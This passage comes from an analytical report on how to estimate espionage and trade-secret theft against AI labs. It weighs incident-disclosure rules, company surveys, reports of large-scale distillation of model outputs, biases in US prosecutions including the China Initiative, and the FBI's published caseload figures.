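Most thefts would instead escape the rule because it covers only material incidents. Jenner & Block, a law firm, explains that the four days start only when the company decides that an incident is material, though it must decide without unreasonable delay. Harm to the company's reputation and competitiveness counts toward materiality, according to Baker McKenzie's *SEC clarifies cybersecurity incident reporting under Item 1.05 on Form 8-K*. But a theft that would ruin a startup may hardly matter to investors in a company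 as large as Google's parent, Alphabet. The rule doesn't cover private companies, as Anthropic was when it filed for its listing.

The disclosure rule also has an exception for the kind of theft most relevant to this report. According to JD Supra, the attorney general can delay a disclosure by telling the SEC in writing that it would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety.

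Few companies have used the mandatory form. Greenberg Traurig (2025), another law firm, counted 41 companies that disclosed a new incident between April 2024 and February 2025. Only 15 of them used the item for material incidents, while the other 26 used one meant for voluntary announcements. The count covers cyber incidents of every kind, so the number that involved stolen secrets must be smaller. The definition may also change, because the SEC's chair has ordered a review of the whole regulation that contains it (Atkins, *SEC Chair Atkins on Reforming Regulation S-K*).

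State of California's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) covers frontier AI and specifically mentions model weights, but it would not require a lab to report the theft of a leading model's full weights unless somebody came to serious harm. This limit was deliberate. An analysis for the California Legislature records an amendment that restricted some kinds of reportable incident to those that actually result in harm. The reports are exempt from the state's public records law, though from 2027 the state will publish an anonymized annual summary that omits anything that would compromise a developer's trade secrets or cybersecurity. The public may therefore learn nothing about thefts, even though large developers must publish how they protect their unreleased weights.

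Of the three, only the EU code covers stolen weights whether or not the theft hurts anyone or matters to investors. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* gives the five-day deadline and lists theft of weights as an example of a serious breach. It is less clear whether the code would call for a report if an employee quietly copied chip designs or research notes. The code is a voluntary way for developers to comply with the EU's AI Act, and the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* was written on the assumption that only about 5 to 15 companies would fall under the relevant obligations. The AI Office has to keep commercial information confidential, so a report to it would not normally reach anyone compiling a public list.

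Lohn suggests that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which oversees security in the information technology sector, might be able to order AI developers to report breaches without a new federal law, which he thinks would be simpler. Those reports would help outsiders estimate the extent of espionage only if CISA published some kind of total.

### What company surveys measure

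Companies that won't report thefts by name may disclose them in a large confidential survey. Bitkom, the trade association of Germany's digital industry, has run such surveys since 2015. In the latest one, 96 percent of companies said that theft, industrial espionage or sabotage had affected them in the past 12 months, or that they suspected it had. Of those that were sure, 37 percent attributed at least one incident to a foreign intelligence service. They make up about a quarter of all the companies surveyed.

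The wording of Bitkom's question explains much of this. It covered theft, espionage and sabotage together, so a company with a stolen laptop could truthfully answer yes. Sixty percent reported or suspected the theft of computers or phones, a higher share than for any other kind of incident. The 45 percent who reported or suspected digital theft of business data are more relevant to espionage against AI labs, but business data includes customer lists and invoices as well as research.

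The answers also change too quickly to be a good measure of crime. The share of companies that were sure they had been victims fell from 87 percent in 2025 to 67 percent in 2026, while the share with only a suspicion rose from 10 to 29 percent. Most likely companies became less confident about what had happened to them, since crime itself is unlikely to have fallen so far in one year. The share of victims who blamed a foreign intelligence service has grown fivefold in three years, from 7 percent in 2023. Some of that growth may be real, but companies also get more information from the authorities than they used to, and they are probably quicker to suspect a foreign state.

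Bitkom's researchers telephoned 1,003 companies between April and June 2026, all with at least 10 employees and €1 million in annual revenue, and spoke to the managers responsible for security. Bitkom reports a margin of error of three percentage points but no response rate. If most companies declined to take part, the sample could overrepresent firms with incidents to report, and the margin of error would not reflect that. Bitkom also takes a position on security spending, recommending that companies devote 20 percent of their IT budgets to it.

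None of these percentages should be applied to AI labs, because an average over a thousand companies is weak evidence about five unusual ones. Multiplying 67 percent by five labs gives three or four victims, but the survey counts affected companies rather than thefts, so the result wouldn't show what happened to each lab or how many times. A frontier lab is a far more attractive target than a German firm with a dozen employees, but it also spends far more on defense, so the rate among labs could be higher or lower than the survey's.

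### Distillation and the lab's own logs

Unlike other ways of taking something from an AI lab, distillation goes through the victim's own service. Anyone who wants to train a model on Claude's answers has to send Claude the questions, and Anthropic can examine that traffic. There is therefore far more data on distillation than on any other method.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributes more than 16 million exchanges, made through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to three Chinese labs. It attributes over 13 million of them to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI, and about 150,000, or less than one percent, to DeepSeek, the best known of the three.

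Anthropic attributed the campaigns using internet addresses, data attached to the requests and, in some cases, reports from other companies that had seen the same behavior. It traced DeepSeek's accounts to particular researchers and matched Moonshot's to the public profiles of senior staff. It detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model during that campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to it within 24 hours.

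Anthropic has not published the underlying logs, so outsiders have to take the attributions largely on trust. Anthropic recognized the campaigns because variations on the same prompt arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts. A smaller or more varied collection would look like ordinary use, so here too, careless and large-scale operations are easier to detect.

Even good records can take a long time to become public. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* reports that Microsoft researchers saw people with alleged links to DeepSeek as early as 2024 pulling large volumes of data from OpenAI's service, more than a year before Anthropic published its figures.

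*China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), a September advisory from the National Security Agency, CISA and the FBI, covers more companies than Anthropic does, but in less detail. It adds Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI to the three companies Anthropic named, and GPT, Gemini and Grok to the models targeted. The agencies put the scale at billions of tokens (the fragments of text that models process) over "millions of exchanges", which is too vague to check against Anthropic's total. They also describe distillation as the core of these companies' AI development, a much stronger claim than Anthropic's.

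Some of the details look careless. The agencies list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. But both American models came out after mid-2025, and R1 came out in January 2025. The agencies may have had later versions of DeepSeek's models in mind, but then the period they give would still be wrong. This doesn't undermine the general finding, which fits what the companies had already reported, but it is a reason to be cautious about the details.

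Including distillation can greatly change an estimate, depending on what one counts. The table compares the two charged thefts under the middle rule with four ways of counting distillation.

| Unit | Number | Multiple of the two charged thefts |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese companies that the agencies accuse | 6 | 3 |
| Pairs of accused company and American developer | At least 16 | 8 |
| Fraudulent accounts, Anthropic only | About 24,000 | 12,000 |
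| Exchanges, Anthropic only | Over 16 million | 8 million |

The pairs best match the ordinary sense of a theft, since each is one company taking from one victim. Counting every exchange would split one theft into many. Counting accounts is not much better, because middlemen who resell access open them in bulk. Anthropic found one network running more than 20,000 at once. Adding Anthropic's three labs to the agencies' six would count them twice, because all three are among the six.

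### Is distillation espionage?

The case for calling the labs' conduct espionage rests on the deception and the result. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, and the labs used false accounts and middlemen to get around that. They wanted abilities that had cost American companies a great deal to develop. Moonshot also tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning traces, the working that leads up to an answer, which is closer to a secret than the answer itself. A company that gets most of the benefit of a rival's model without stealing it does the rival much the same harm as theft would. Just Security reports that Dmitri Alperovitch, a co-founder of the security company CrowdStrike, calls it theft.

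On the other hand, the labs collected the product that Anthropic sells, and nobody obtained Claude's weights or code. Anthropic calls distillation a widely used and legitimate method, and Fortune (2026) raised the question of where standard industry practice begins. The American developers also trained their own models on material scraped from the internet, often without permission, which makes their complaint sound a little hypocritical. Breaking a supplier's terms of service is normally a matter for a civil court.

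Current law doesn't settle whether distillation is illegal. Lohn told the commission it was uncertain whether the practice violates the main federal laws on computer fraud, digital copyright or economic espionage. Even Just Security, which argues for sanctions, acknowledges that whether outputs can be trade secrets is a novel question. It suggests a computer fraud charge might fit better because of the fake accounts. In April 2026 senators introduced a bill to deter such copying, which Lohn thought might help make it explicitly illegal.

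The evidence of state involvement is also weak. The agencies say the companies acted "likely with Chinese government awareness", but that doesn't show that the government directed the campaigns, so on this evidence they do not count as state-directed theft.

The objections are strong enough that any estimate should count distillation campaigns separately. "Industrial-scale copying of model outputs" describes them accurately, while "espionage" implies that someone obtained a secret, which is disputed. Adding the campaigns to *C* would also invalidate the formula *C* ÷ *p*, because they became public through company and agency announcements, not criminal charges.

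## What prosecutors charge and courts uphold

A theft that a company notices and reports to the FBI may still never lead to a public charge. The suspect may be in another country, or the only good evidence may be an intercepted message that the government won't reveal. Obstacles like these lower the charging probability, *p*. Prosecutors can also mistakenly charge people who stole nothing, which makes *C* too high.

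### From a known theft to a public charge

Prosecutors can charge a suspect who is abroad, but they have less reason to, because the case may never reach trial. The United States has no extradition treaty with China or Taiwan (Air Freight News, *Chinese chipmaker cleared in US criminal trade secrets case*). *Racial Disparities in Economic Espionage Act Prosecutions* (Kim 2021) covers 276 people charged under the Act between 1996 and 2020, 17 of whom prosecutors charged publicly while they were out of reach. The government does sometimes catch such people. In 2018 the Justice Department announced the extradition of a Chinese intelligence officer accused of trying to recruit a defense contractor's employee to steal jet engine secrets (Demers 2018). But a hacker who copies a lab's weights from an office in Shanghai is much less likely to appear in *C* than an engineer who copies them in California.

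Prosecutors also need the victim to explain its secrets at trial, which a company may not want to do if it can get its files back through a lawsuit. *Economic Espionage*, a chapter of the Department of Justice's manual for prosecutors, says they should consider whether a civil remedy would work, as well as the scale of the crime, the type of secret, the injury to the owner and the deterrent value of a prosecution. It also says the Economic Espionage Act is not meant to criminalize every theft of trade secrets. Evidence of a foreign government's involvement is a reason to prosecute, so these factors probably exclude more ordinary job-changers than spies.

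Classified evidence can keep a case from being prosecuted. Prosecutors can't use it, even to meet their duty to share material with the defense, without coordinating with the agency that classified it, according to the Department of Justice's *National Security*. They also need that agency's agreement to show it to a grand jury. If the agency would rather protect a source inside a foreign intelligence service, prosecutors may have to drop the case. Only four senior officials can authorize that decision on national security grounds, and the department must report such decisions to Congress. Those reports would be one of the few direct measurements of any filter between espionage and public prosecution, although they would miss cases that an intelligence agency never brought to prosecutors. Classified evidence can also complicate cases that don't involve spying. Bloomberg Law's *US Drops $300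 Million Fraud Case That Spotlighted Brian Kahn* (2026) reports that prosecutors dropped the case in June 2026 after saying that some of the evidence was classified, though they gave no reason for the dismissal.

An arrest also ends the government's chance to learn more by leaving the suspect alone. Counterintelligence officers who find a spy at a lab might watch whom he meets, feed him false designs, or persuade him to work for them. The government might also expel a foreign official without announcing it. In economic espionage cases, prosecutors have to consult the Justice Department's National Security Division before making an arrest or even getting a search warrant, which gives officials a chance to weigh these alternatives. Nobody outside the government knows how often they choose one. They presumably do so mostly with professional spies, because an engineer who copied files to start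 a company has no handler to follow.

Prosecutors may choose a charge that is easier to prove. Economic espionage charges need approval from the head of the Justice Department's National Security Division, while for ordinary trade secret theft the department only urges prosecutors to consult its specialists. Prosecutors might also charge a suspected thief with lying to investigators or breaking visa rules, and a search for trade secret cases would then miss him. But a minor charge can also be what remains after a suspicion turns out to be wrong, so someone compiling cases can't count lesser charges as hidden thefts without examining each one. Gorski and Toomey (2021), two lawyers at the American Civil Liberties Union, describe the case of Sherry Chen, a hydrologist at the National Weather Service. Prosecutors looked for evidence of espionage and found none, then charged her with making false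 statements and unlawfully downloading data, and dropped those charges five months later.

A court may keep an indictment sealed because a suspect who learned of it might avoid traveling to a country that would arrest him. Kim's data include people whose indictments became public only after their arrest. An indictment of someone who never leaves China could stay sealed for decades.

A known theft ends in a public charge only if it passes all six filters. If each filter independently let through 80% of known thefts, about a quarter would end in a public charge (0.8⁶ ≈ 0.26). If each let through half, fewer than one in sixty would. In reality the filters overlap, since a foreign intelligence officer is likely to be out of reach, known through classified sources and worth watching. This overlap means that more thefts end in a public charge than the multiplication suggests, but it also makes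 the public cases differ even more from the hidden ones.

### Why recent years always look quiet

Building a case takes time, and some prosecutions last longer than most AI companies have existed. Prosecutors accused Walter Liew, a California engineer, of supplying stolen DuPont technology to Chinese companies between 1998 and 2011. They charged him in 2011 and the companies in 2012, but the companies' trial did not begin until July 2026.

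Delays between thefts and charges can create a false decline. Suppose ten of each year's thefts eventually lead to charges, two in the year of the theft and two in each of the next four years. At the end of 2026, the public cases will include ten thefts from 2022, eight from 2023, six from 2024, four from 2025 and two from 2026. Theft will appear to have fallen by 80 percent even though the rate stayed the same.

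The delays in this example are invented, but any real delay lowers the counts for recent years in the same way. Sorting cases by the date of the charge wouldn't solve the problem, because a burst of indictments in 2026 might come from thefts in 2023. A better method is to record the dates of both the theft and the charge, use older cases to estimate how long charges take, and scale up the recent counts accordingly, but there are too few AI cases to do this well. The problem is also worse for AI than for most industries, because the labs' secrets have gained most of their value in the past few years, for which the record is least complete.

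### The China Initiative

More prosecutions can also mean that officials are looking harder. CSIS's *Survey of Suspected Chinese Linked Espionage in the United States since 2000* (2022) dates 74 percent of its 152 incidents to 2010–2020, but says the increase may partly reflect greater attention and a government more willing to name China after 2007.

The Justice Department launched the China Initiative in November 2018 to counter trade secret theft, hacking and economic espionage. MIT Technology Review's database of the initiative, published in December 2021, lists 77 cases and more than 150 defendants. Only 19 of the cases included a charge under the Economic Espionage Act. Courts had convicted about a quarter of the defendants by then, though many cases were still open.

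Bloomberg News counted 50 indictments from the department's web page and got a similar result. The largest group, 38 percent, accused academics of fraud for failing to disclose ties to Chinese universities, according to the South China Morning Post. None of those academics was accused of spying, and almost half of the cases against them had collapsed. Only 20 percent of the indictments alleged economic espionage, and most of those were unresolved. Citing all 77 cases in the MIT database as Chinese thefts of American secrets would overstate the number about fourfold, even if every accusation were true.

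Some of these cases probably began with a genuine suspicion of theft, but Michael German, a former FBI agent, said in the Los Angeles Times' *Why Trump's anti-spy 'China Initiative' is unraveling* (2021) that the FBI and the Justice Department were under pressure to produce indictments with a link to China that would match the political rhetoric. On a single day in July 2021, prosecutors dropped charges against five researchers accused of lying about ties to the Chinese military. The following January they dropped all charges against Gang Chen, an MIT scientist whose family had spent 371 days in what he called "a living hell", according to Axios' *DOJ's China Initiative under scrutiny as cases fall apart* (2022).

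Olsen, who then led the Justice Department's National Security Division, ended the China Initiative in February 2022 and replaced it with a broader strategy that also covers Russia, Iran and North Korea (Olsen, 2022, *Countering Nation-State Threats*). He said the division would supervise decisions about whether to handle China-related cases as civil rather than criminal matters, according to Bloomberg's *DOJ Ends Trump's Troubled 'China Initiative' After Failures, Criticism* (2022). The same theft might therefore have led to an indictment in 2019 and a civil settlement in 2023, so fewer prosecutions after 2022 wouldn't show that China had started stealing less.

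### Who gets charged

Kim's study is a better guide than the initiative's own list because it starts from court filings in cases where prosecutors alleged theft. The study, published by the Committee of 100, an association of prominent Chinese Americans, covers 276 defendants in 190 cases. Only 31 of the defendants, or 11 percent, faced an economic espionage charge. The alleged beneficiary was a person or organization in China for 46 percent of defendants and an American one for 42 percent.

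The Department of Justice said in 2021 that about 80 percent of its economic espionage prosecutions alleged conduct that would benefit the Chinese state. That figure and Kim's 46 percent measure different things, although Guo (2021), in *US unfairly targeting Chinese over industrial spying, says report*, treats them as a direct contradiction. The department's 80 percent covers only economic espionage charges, which all require a foreign government to benefit, while Kim's 46 percent covers mostly plain theft charges. For trade secret theft cases, the department said about 60 percent had "at least some nexus to China", which is a looser test than benefit. Kim also includes cases going back to 1996, when fewer involved China.

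The average number of defendants per year rose from 13.1 under President Obama to 16.3 in President Trump's first three years. Guo reports that the number of cases fell from 105 under Obama to 52 under Trump, but those are Kim's figures for defendants, and they compare eight years with three and a half.

People of Chinese descent made up 16 percent of defendants from 1996 to 2008 and more than half from 2009. Kim found that 11 percent of defendants with Western names were never convicted or were convicted only of false statements and similar offenses arising from the investigation. The figure was 26 percent for defendants with Asian names and about a third for those among them he classed as US citizens. This suggests that prosecutors brought weaker cases against people of Asian descent. A second study, summarized in SCCEI's *Racial Profiling under the Economic Espionage Act*, found that defendants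 of Chinese heritage were more likely to be acquitted or have their cases dismissed, and that those found guilty tended to get harsher sentences.

Weaker charges alone don't change China's apparent share much. The sample has 104 defendants with Chinese names and 137 with Western ones, so Chinese names make up 43 percent of the two groups. Removing the 25 percent of Chinese-named and 11 percent of Western-named defendants whom Kim codes as possibly innocent leaves about 78 and 122, which lowers the Chinese share only to 39 percent. Unequal attention could have a much larger effect. If investigators look twice as hard at employees with Chinese names, they may find twice as many real thefts among them. Conviction rates wouldn't reveal this bias, because every resulting conviction could be sound.

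Press releases also give a biased sample of defendants. The Justice Department issued them for 83 percent of defendants with Chinese names and 51 percent of those with Western names. Someone who relied only on press releases would therefore find about 86 Chinese names and 70 Western ones, even though the court files contain more Western names. This is a strong reason to search court records, although doing so takes longer.

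Court files don't record race, so Kim inferred it from names, and he presumed that defendants were citizens unless an indictment or press release said otherwise. He couldn't control for how serious each theft was, which matters especially for his findings on sentences. He coded only about 70 defendants as Asian American, even before excluding pending cases, so the figure of one in three rests on roughly 20 people. Prosecutors also sometimes drop charges against guilty people, for instance when a judge excludes key evidence.

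Mulvenon, in *Economic Espionage and Trade Secret Theft Cases in the US*, criticizes the methods of an earlier version of Kim's study and argues that nationality, not ethnicity, is the key variable in China-related cases. Nationality may explain part of the pattern, since Kim identified 44 percent of defendants of Chinese descent as Chinese nationals. But it doesn't explain why so many cases against American citizens of Asian descent failed. Nationality could be a good predictor of theft for China, and investigators could still have wrongly used ethnicity as a proxy for it.

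The government denied that prejudice motivated its cases. The National Association of Scholars, which opposed ending the program, reported in *Department of Justice Announces the End of the China Initiative* that Olsen's review of the initiative found no evidence of bias. Olsen also said the department stood behind its pending cases, Michigan Public (2022) reported. Margaret Lewis, a law professor who reviewed Kim's study, accepted the government's argument that unequal effects do not prove discriminatory intent, but still thought the initiative was fatally flawed. She added that the data do not measure the scale of the threat from China. Lewis (2021), in *What We Know—and Know We Don't Know—About Economic Espionage and Being 'Chinese'*, stresses how much about that threat remains unknown.

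False charges distort an estimate of all thefts less than uncharged thefts do. In Kim's completed cases, 70 percent of defendants were convicted of trade secret theft. Even if every other defendant had stolen nothing, charges would overstate real thefts by a factor of only about 1.4 (1 ÷ 0.7). The number of thefts that never led to charges could easily be several times the number that did.

### Three cases that failed

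The prosecution of Anming Hu, a nanotechnologist at the University of Tennessee, should not appear in any count of thefts. The FBI began investigating him in 2018 on suspicion of economic espionage and secret participation in a Chinese talent program. Both suspicions proved unfounded (Thomas, 2021, *Judge Acquits Nanotechnologist as Pressure Mounts on DOJ China Initiative*). The investigation then turned to whether Hu had hidden a part-time job at a Beijing university from NASA, which generally can't fund collaboration with China. The jury couldn't agree on a verdict, and in September 2021 Judge Thomas Varlan acquitted him. Varlan noted that Hu had readily told his NASA contacts about his Chinese collaborations, and that NASA had received the research it paid for.

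The case against the chipmaker Fujian Jinhua is much more useful as evidence of theft. In 2018 prosecutors charged it, the Taiwanese chipmaker UMC and three engineers with conspiring to steal memory-chip designs from the American company Micron. UMC pleaded guilty to one count of trade secret theft in 2020 and paid $60 million. The Department of Justice's *Taiwan Company Pleads Guilty to Trade Secret Theft in Criminal Case* sets out what UMC admitted. Two engineers had brought Micron's files to UMC, whose IT department found some on a work computer. A senior manager then approved two laptops disconnected from UMC's network so that staff could keep using the files without being noticed. That manager later became president of Fujian Jinhua.

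In February 2024 Judge Maxine Chesney acquitted Fujian Jinhua, ruling that prosecutors had not proved that the company misappropriated Micron's data. The three engineers never appeared in court, and Micron had settled with Fujian Jinhua two months earlier. A list of thefts should still include the case, because UMC's guilty plea establishes that somebody stole the designs, though a list of thefts by Chinese state-owned companies should mark it as charged but not proved.

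In the DuPont case, prosecutors said Chinese officials had enlisted Liew to obtain a process for making titanium dioxide, a white pigment. He allegedly signed contracts worth about $28 million with Pangang, a Chinese state-owned group. A court convicted him in 2014 and sentenced him to 15 years. Pangang spent years disputing whether prosecutors had properly delivered the summons and claiming immunity as part of a foreign state. It lost the immunity argument twice on appeal, and its trial began on July 7, 2026. Six days later the government dropped the charges permanently and gave no reason, according to Sidley's *DOJ Ends 15-Year-Old Economic Espionage Case*.

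The government was late in disclosing some FBI interview notes that it had previously said did not exist. David Ryan, a defense lawyer, called this "a pretty significant unforced error" but cautioned against assuming it caused the dismissal, according to Munger, Tolles & Olson's *David Ryan Quoted in MLex on DOJ's Midtrial Dismissal* (2026). Witnesses may have been the problem, since memories fade in old cases and lawyers often haven't recorded testimony in advance, as Ryan noted in Munger, Tolles & Olson's *David Ryan Quoted in Daily Journal on DOJ's Midtrial Dismissal* (2026). Whatever the reason for the dismissal, Liew's conviction is still evidence of the theft, and dropping the charges against Pangang doesn't establish whether the company was guilty.

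### What an acquittal shows

A criminal court can convict only if prosecutors prove every element of a crime beyond a reasonable doubt. A judge who thinks it 70 percent likely that a defendant meant to help Beijing should acquit him of economic espionage. Someone estimating how often such thefts occur should still count the case as 70 percent likely to be one.

How far an acquittal should change an estimate depends on how often prosecutors would fail even if the accusation were true. Suppose an analyst thinks it equally likely that a thief did or did not intend to benefit a foreign government. Suppose also that prosecutors fail to prove this intent in 80 percent of cases where it existed and 95 percent of cases where it didn't. The chance that he had the intent, given an acquittal, is

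(0.5 × 0.80) ÷ (0.5 × 0.80 + 0.5 × 0.95) ≈ 46 percent

The acquittal has lowered the estimate by only four points. If prosecutors failed only 40 percent of the time when the intent existed, it would have lowered the estimate to about 30 percent. These rates are illustrative, but the higher failure rate behind the four-point drop seems closer to the truth for secret dealings with a foreign state, because most of the witnesses and documents are abroad.

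Acquittals are still some evidence of how common state links are. Ryan describes economic espionage prosecutions as "heavily vetted", so prosecutors presumably bring the cases where their evidence of a state link is strongest. If they keep losing on that point, the link may be less common than officials believe. Miller (2026), in *Ex-Google engineer acquitted of economic espionage after US jury conviction*, reported that Judge Vince Chhabria called Linwei Ding's trial a rare one in which the government won a conviction without enough evidence on one element.

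The table gives the direction of each bias in a count of public charges.

| Filter or error | Effect on the count | How well its size is known |
|---|---|---|
| Suspect out of reach | Too low, especially for foreign hackers | Poorly; Kim found 17 public charges, but nobody has counted the suspects left uncharged |
| Victim unwilling to help | Too low, especially where a lawsuit is enough | Poorly |
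| Classified evidence | Too low, especially for state-directed theft | Partly known to the government and Congress |
| Watching, expelling or turning the suspect | Too low, especially for professional spies | Unknown outside the government |
| Lesser charge | Too low if the list covers only theft charges; too high if it treats every China-related case as theft | Partly, by checking each case |
| Sealed indictment | Too low, sometimes only for a while | Known to the government |
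| Delay before charges | Too low for recent years | Fairly well for older industries, poorly for AI |
| Extra attention to China | Too high for China's share | Disputed |
| Charges against innocent people | Too high | Fairly well; at most about 1.4 times in Kim's completed cases |
| Unequal press coverage by the Justice Department | Too high for China's share in lists built from press releases | Well for 1996–2020 |

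## Reading the FBI's figures on China investigations

Many of these filters apply only after the FBI has opened an investigation, so a count of investigations should include some thefts that a count of charges misses. The FBI occasionally publishes such counts, mostly in its director's speeches and testimony. The counts are in the thousands, compared with a handful of AI cases in court. But these figures cover everything the bureau investigates in connection with China, and nobody outside the government can check them.

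### Wray's totals

Christopher Wray, the FBI's director from 2017 to January 2025, gave nearly all the public totals. His best-known figures come from a July 2020 speech at the Hudson Institute, a think tank that published the transcript. Taipei Times (2019) reported his Senate testimony from a year before the speech, and Axios (2020) covered an interview he gave two weeks before it. Defense One's *FBI Opens a Case on Chinese Activity ‘Every 10 Hours’* (2021) and Breaking Defense's *Global Threats* both quote his April 2021 testimony. Townhall's *FBI Director Reveals the One Threat to US* (2022) is the source for early 2022.

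| Date | Setting | What Wray said |
|---|---|---|
| July 23, 2019 | Senate Judiciary Committee | "about a thousand-plus investigations" into attempted theft of intellectual property, "almost all leading back to China" |
| June 24, 2020 | Fox News interview | More than 2,000 active investigations that link back to the Chinese government; economic espionage investigations up about 1,300 percent in a decade |
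| July 7, 2020 | Hudson Institute speech | "nearly 5,000 active FBI counterintelligence cases", of which "almost half are related to China"; a new China case "about every 10 hours" |
| April 14, 2021 | Senate Intelligence Committee | "over 2,000 investigations that tie back to the Chinese government"; economic espionage up 1,300 percent "over the last several years"; a new investigation "every 10 hours" |
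| Later in 2021 and early 2022 | Several statements, including an NBC News interview | A new case every 12 hours, or two a day; more than 2,000 under way |
| October 2023 | Television interview | About 2,000 active investigations into Chinese government efforts to steal information |

Most of these numbers are caseloads, which count the investigations open at one time. Adding the 2,000 from 2020 to the 2,000 from 2021 would count many cases twice. At one new case every 10 hours, the FBI would have opened about 700 between the June 2020 interview and the April 2021 hearing, so at least 1,300 of the 2,000 cases open at the hearing must already have been open at the time of the interview.

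The caseload very probably did not double between July 2019 and June 2020, although it appears to when Wray's two totals are compared. At the same rate, the FBI would have opened about 800 cases in those 11 months, so it could hardly have added a thousand even if it had closed none. The two totals most likely cover different things. In 2019 Wray was talking about stolen intellectual property, including cases about the illegal export of sensitive goods, while in 2020 he meant anything that linked back to China's government.

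The October 2023 figure is harder to interpret. If Wray meant only the theft of information, such investigations had roughly doubled since 2019, and the total for China must have been well above 2,000. But he may instead have reused a familiar round number with a new description. Anyone who quotes "2,000 investigations" should include the date and the description.

### How long a case stays open

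A year has 8,760 hours, so one new case every 10 hours is 876 a year, and one every 12 hours is 730. If the caseload is steady, the average time a case stays open follows from a standard result in queueing theory:

average duration = cases open ÷ cases opened per year

With 2,000 cases open, the average case would stay open for 2,000 ÷ 876 ≈ 2.3 years at the faster rate and 2,000 ÷ 730 ≈ 2.7 years at the slower one. If "almost half" of nearly 5,000 means 2,400, the averages rise to 2.7 and 3.3 years.

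The calculation depends on the FBI closing cases about as fast as it opens them. Wray's figures are too vague to show this directly, since "more than 2,000" could mean 2,050 or 2,900. But the FBI must have opened well over a thousand China cases between June 2020 and early 2022. If it had closed none, the total would have passed 3,000, and Wray would presumably have said so. So the bureau seems to have been closing several hundred China cases a year.

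Cases can average two or three years even if many close much sooner. Suppose half of all cases close after six months because the suspicion came to nothing. For the overall average to be 2.3 years, the other half would have to last about four years. These long cases would be only half of those opened, but nearly 90 percent of those open on any given day. A caseload therefore overrepresents long investigations and includes few of the many that agents dropped quickly.

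The change from one new case every 10 hours to one every 12 is a 17 percent fall in the rate, though it may only reflect rounding. In early 2022, when he was using the slower rate, Wray called China's economic espionage "more brazen, more damaging than ever before", Townhall reported. Both could be true, since fewer cases can do more damage, but the number of new cases was not the evidence for his claim.

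### Fourteen times an unknown number

A rise of 1,300 percent means that a number has become 14 times as large. Wray did not give the starting number or the final one, so the percentage does not show the scale of the problem. The FBI's economic espionage investigations related to China could have risen from 10 to 140 by 2020, or from about 71 to 1,000.

The stated period also changed. Defense One (2020) reported the increase as occurring over the past decade, which is about 30 percent growth a year. By April 2021 Wray was saying "the last several years". If that meant five years, growth would have been about 70 percent a year. The percentage stayed the same for ten months, so he was probably repeating an old calculation.

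In his 2021 testimony, Wray limited the fourteenfold increase to "the economic espionage side alone". Axios's wording makes it easy to assume that the increase covered all 2,000 investigations, which would imply a starting figure of about 143. A low starting figure, whatever its exact value, could reflect how little the FBI was looking for theft around 2010, as well as how little theft there was.

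### What it takes to open an investigation

The attorney general's 2008 guidelines for the FBI set out three levels of inquiry. Each requires more evidence than the one before and allows more intrusive methods.

| Level | What agents need | What they can do |
|---|---|---|
| Assessment | An authorized purpose, such as following up a tip; no evidence of a particular crime | Search public and government records, interview people, use informants, watch someone in public |
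| Preliminary investigation | Information or an allegation that a crime or national security threat may exist | Almost anything lawful except wiretaps and searches that need a warrant; six months, with extensions |
| Full investigation | Specific facts that reasonably indicate a crime or threat | Any lawful method, including wiretaps and searches if a court approves |

If a lab tells the FBI that an engineer has been making unexplained trips to Shanghai, that might justify an assessment. If a colleague then says that the engineer has been copying chip designs, agents could open a preliminary investigation on the allegation alone. Server logs showing that the engineer uploaded the designs would support a full investigation. None of these steps requires the FBI to think it more likely than not that the engineer stole anything.

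Wray did not say which levels of investigation his totals included. Under the guidelines, only preliminary and full investigations count as "predicated investigations", so he probably left out assessments. Even so, some of the 2,000 may have been based on little more than an accusation. Anming Hu, the Tennessee scientist whom a judge acquitted in 2021, was under investigation for economic espionage from 2018, and his case was presumably among them for a while.

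### What the China cases are about

The FBI's counterintelligence work covers far more than stolen technology. Kash Patel, who became director in February 2025, told a Senate subcommittee in May 2026 that foreign adversaries seek defense secrets, recruit federal employees and soldiers, and try to influence American politics (Patel, 2026, *A Review of the President's Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request*). He also mentioned companies that evade export controls and academics who use American grants to benefit foreign governments. His examples included a former Air Force pilot accused of helping to train Chinese military pilots, and seven Chinese researchers charged with trying to smuggle biological materials into the country.

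None of those people is accused of taking anything from an AI lab. The only AI case Patel mentioned was Linwei Ding's, whose espionage convictions the judge had not yet overturned.

The FBI does not appear to have published a breakdown for AI labs, or even for AI companies in general, and none of the statements by Wray or Patel includes one. The labs' share of the 2,000 investigations can't be estimated from the total alone. It could be 0.1 percent (two cases) or 5 percent (100 cases).

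The FBI's figures could also miss some attacks on labs. Patel's testimony covers hacking by foreign governments under a separate heading, with its own budget and staff. If the FBI files the hacking of a lab as a cyber case, the counterintelligence totals may not include it.

### Why so few investigations end in charges

MIT Technology Review's list of 77 China Initiative cases averages about 25 a year. In the same period, the FBI opened 730 to 876 China investigations a year, or roughly 30 to 35 for every case on the list. Only about six cases a year included a charge under the Economic Espionage Act, or one for every 120 to 140 investigations.

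These ratios are rough. The list leaves out some prosecutions related to China, and many charges came from investigations that began years earlier, when the FBI may have been opening fewer. One investigation can also lead to charges against several people, or several investigations to a single case. But even if the true number of prosecutions were twice the number listed, more than nine in ten investigations would have ended without a public charge or still be open.

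The gap has several possible explanations:

- **Innocence.** The person did nothing wrong. This must be common, given how little agents need to start.
- **Weak evidence.** Agents still suspect the person, but can't prove it beyond a reasonable doubt.
- **Secrecy.** The proof is classified, or the FBI would rather watch the suspect than arrest him. Some counterintelligence cases are meant to gather intelligence and were never likely to reach a court.
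- **Other remedies.** The government cancels a visa, expels the person or warns the employer.

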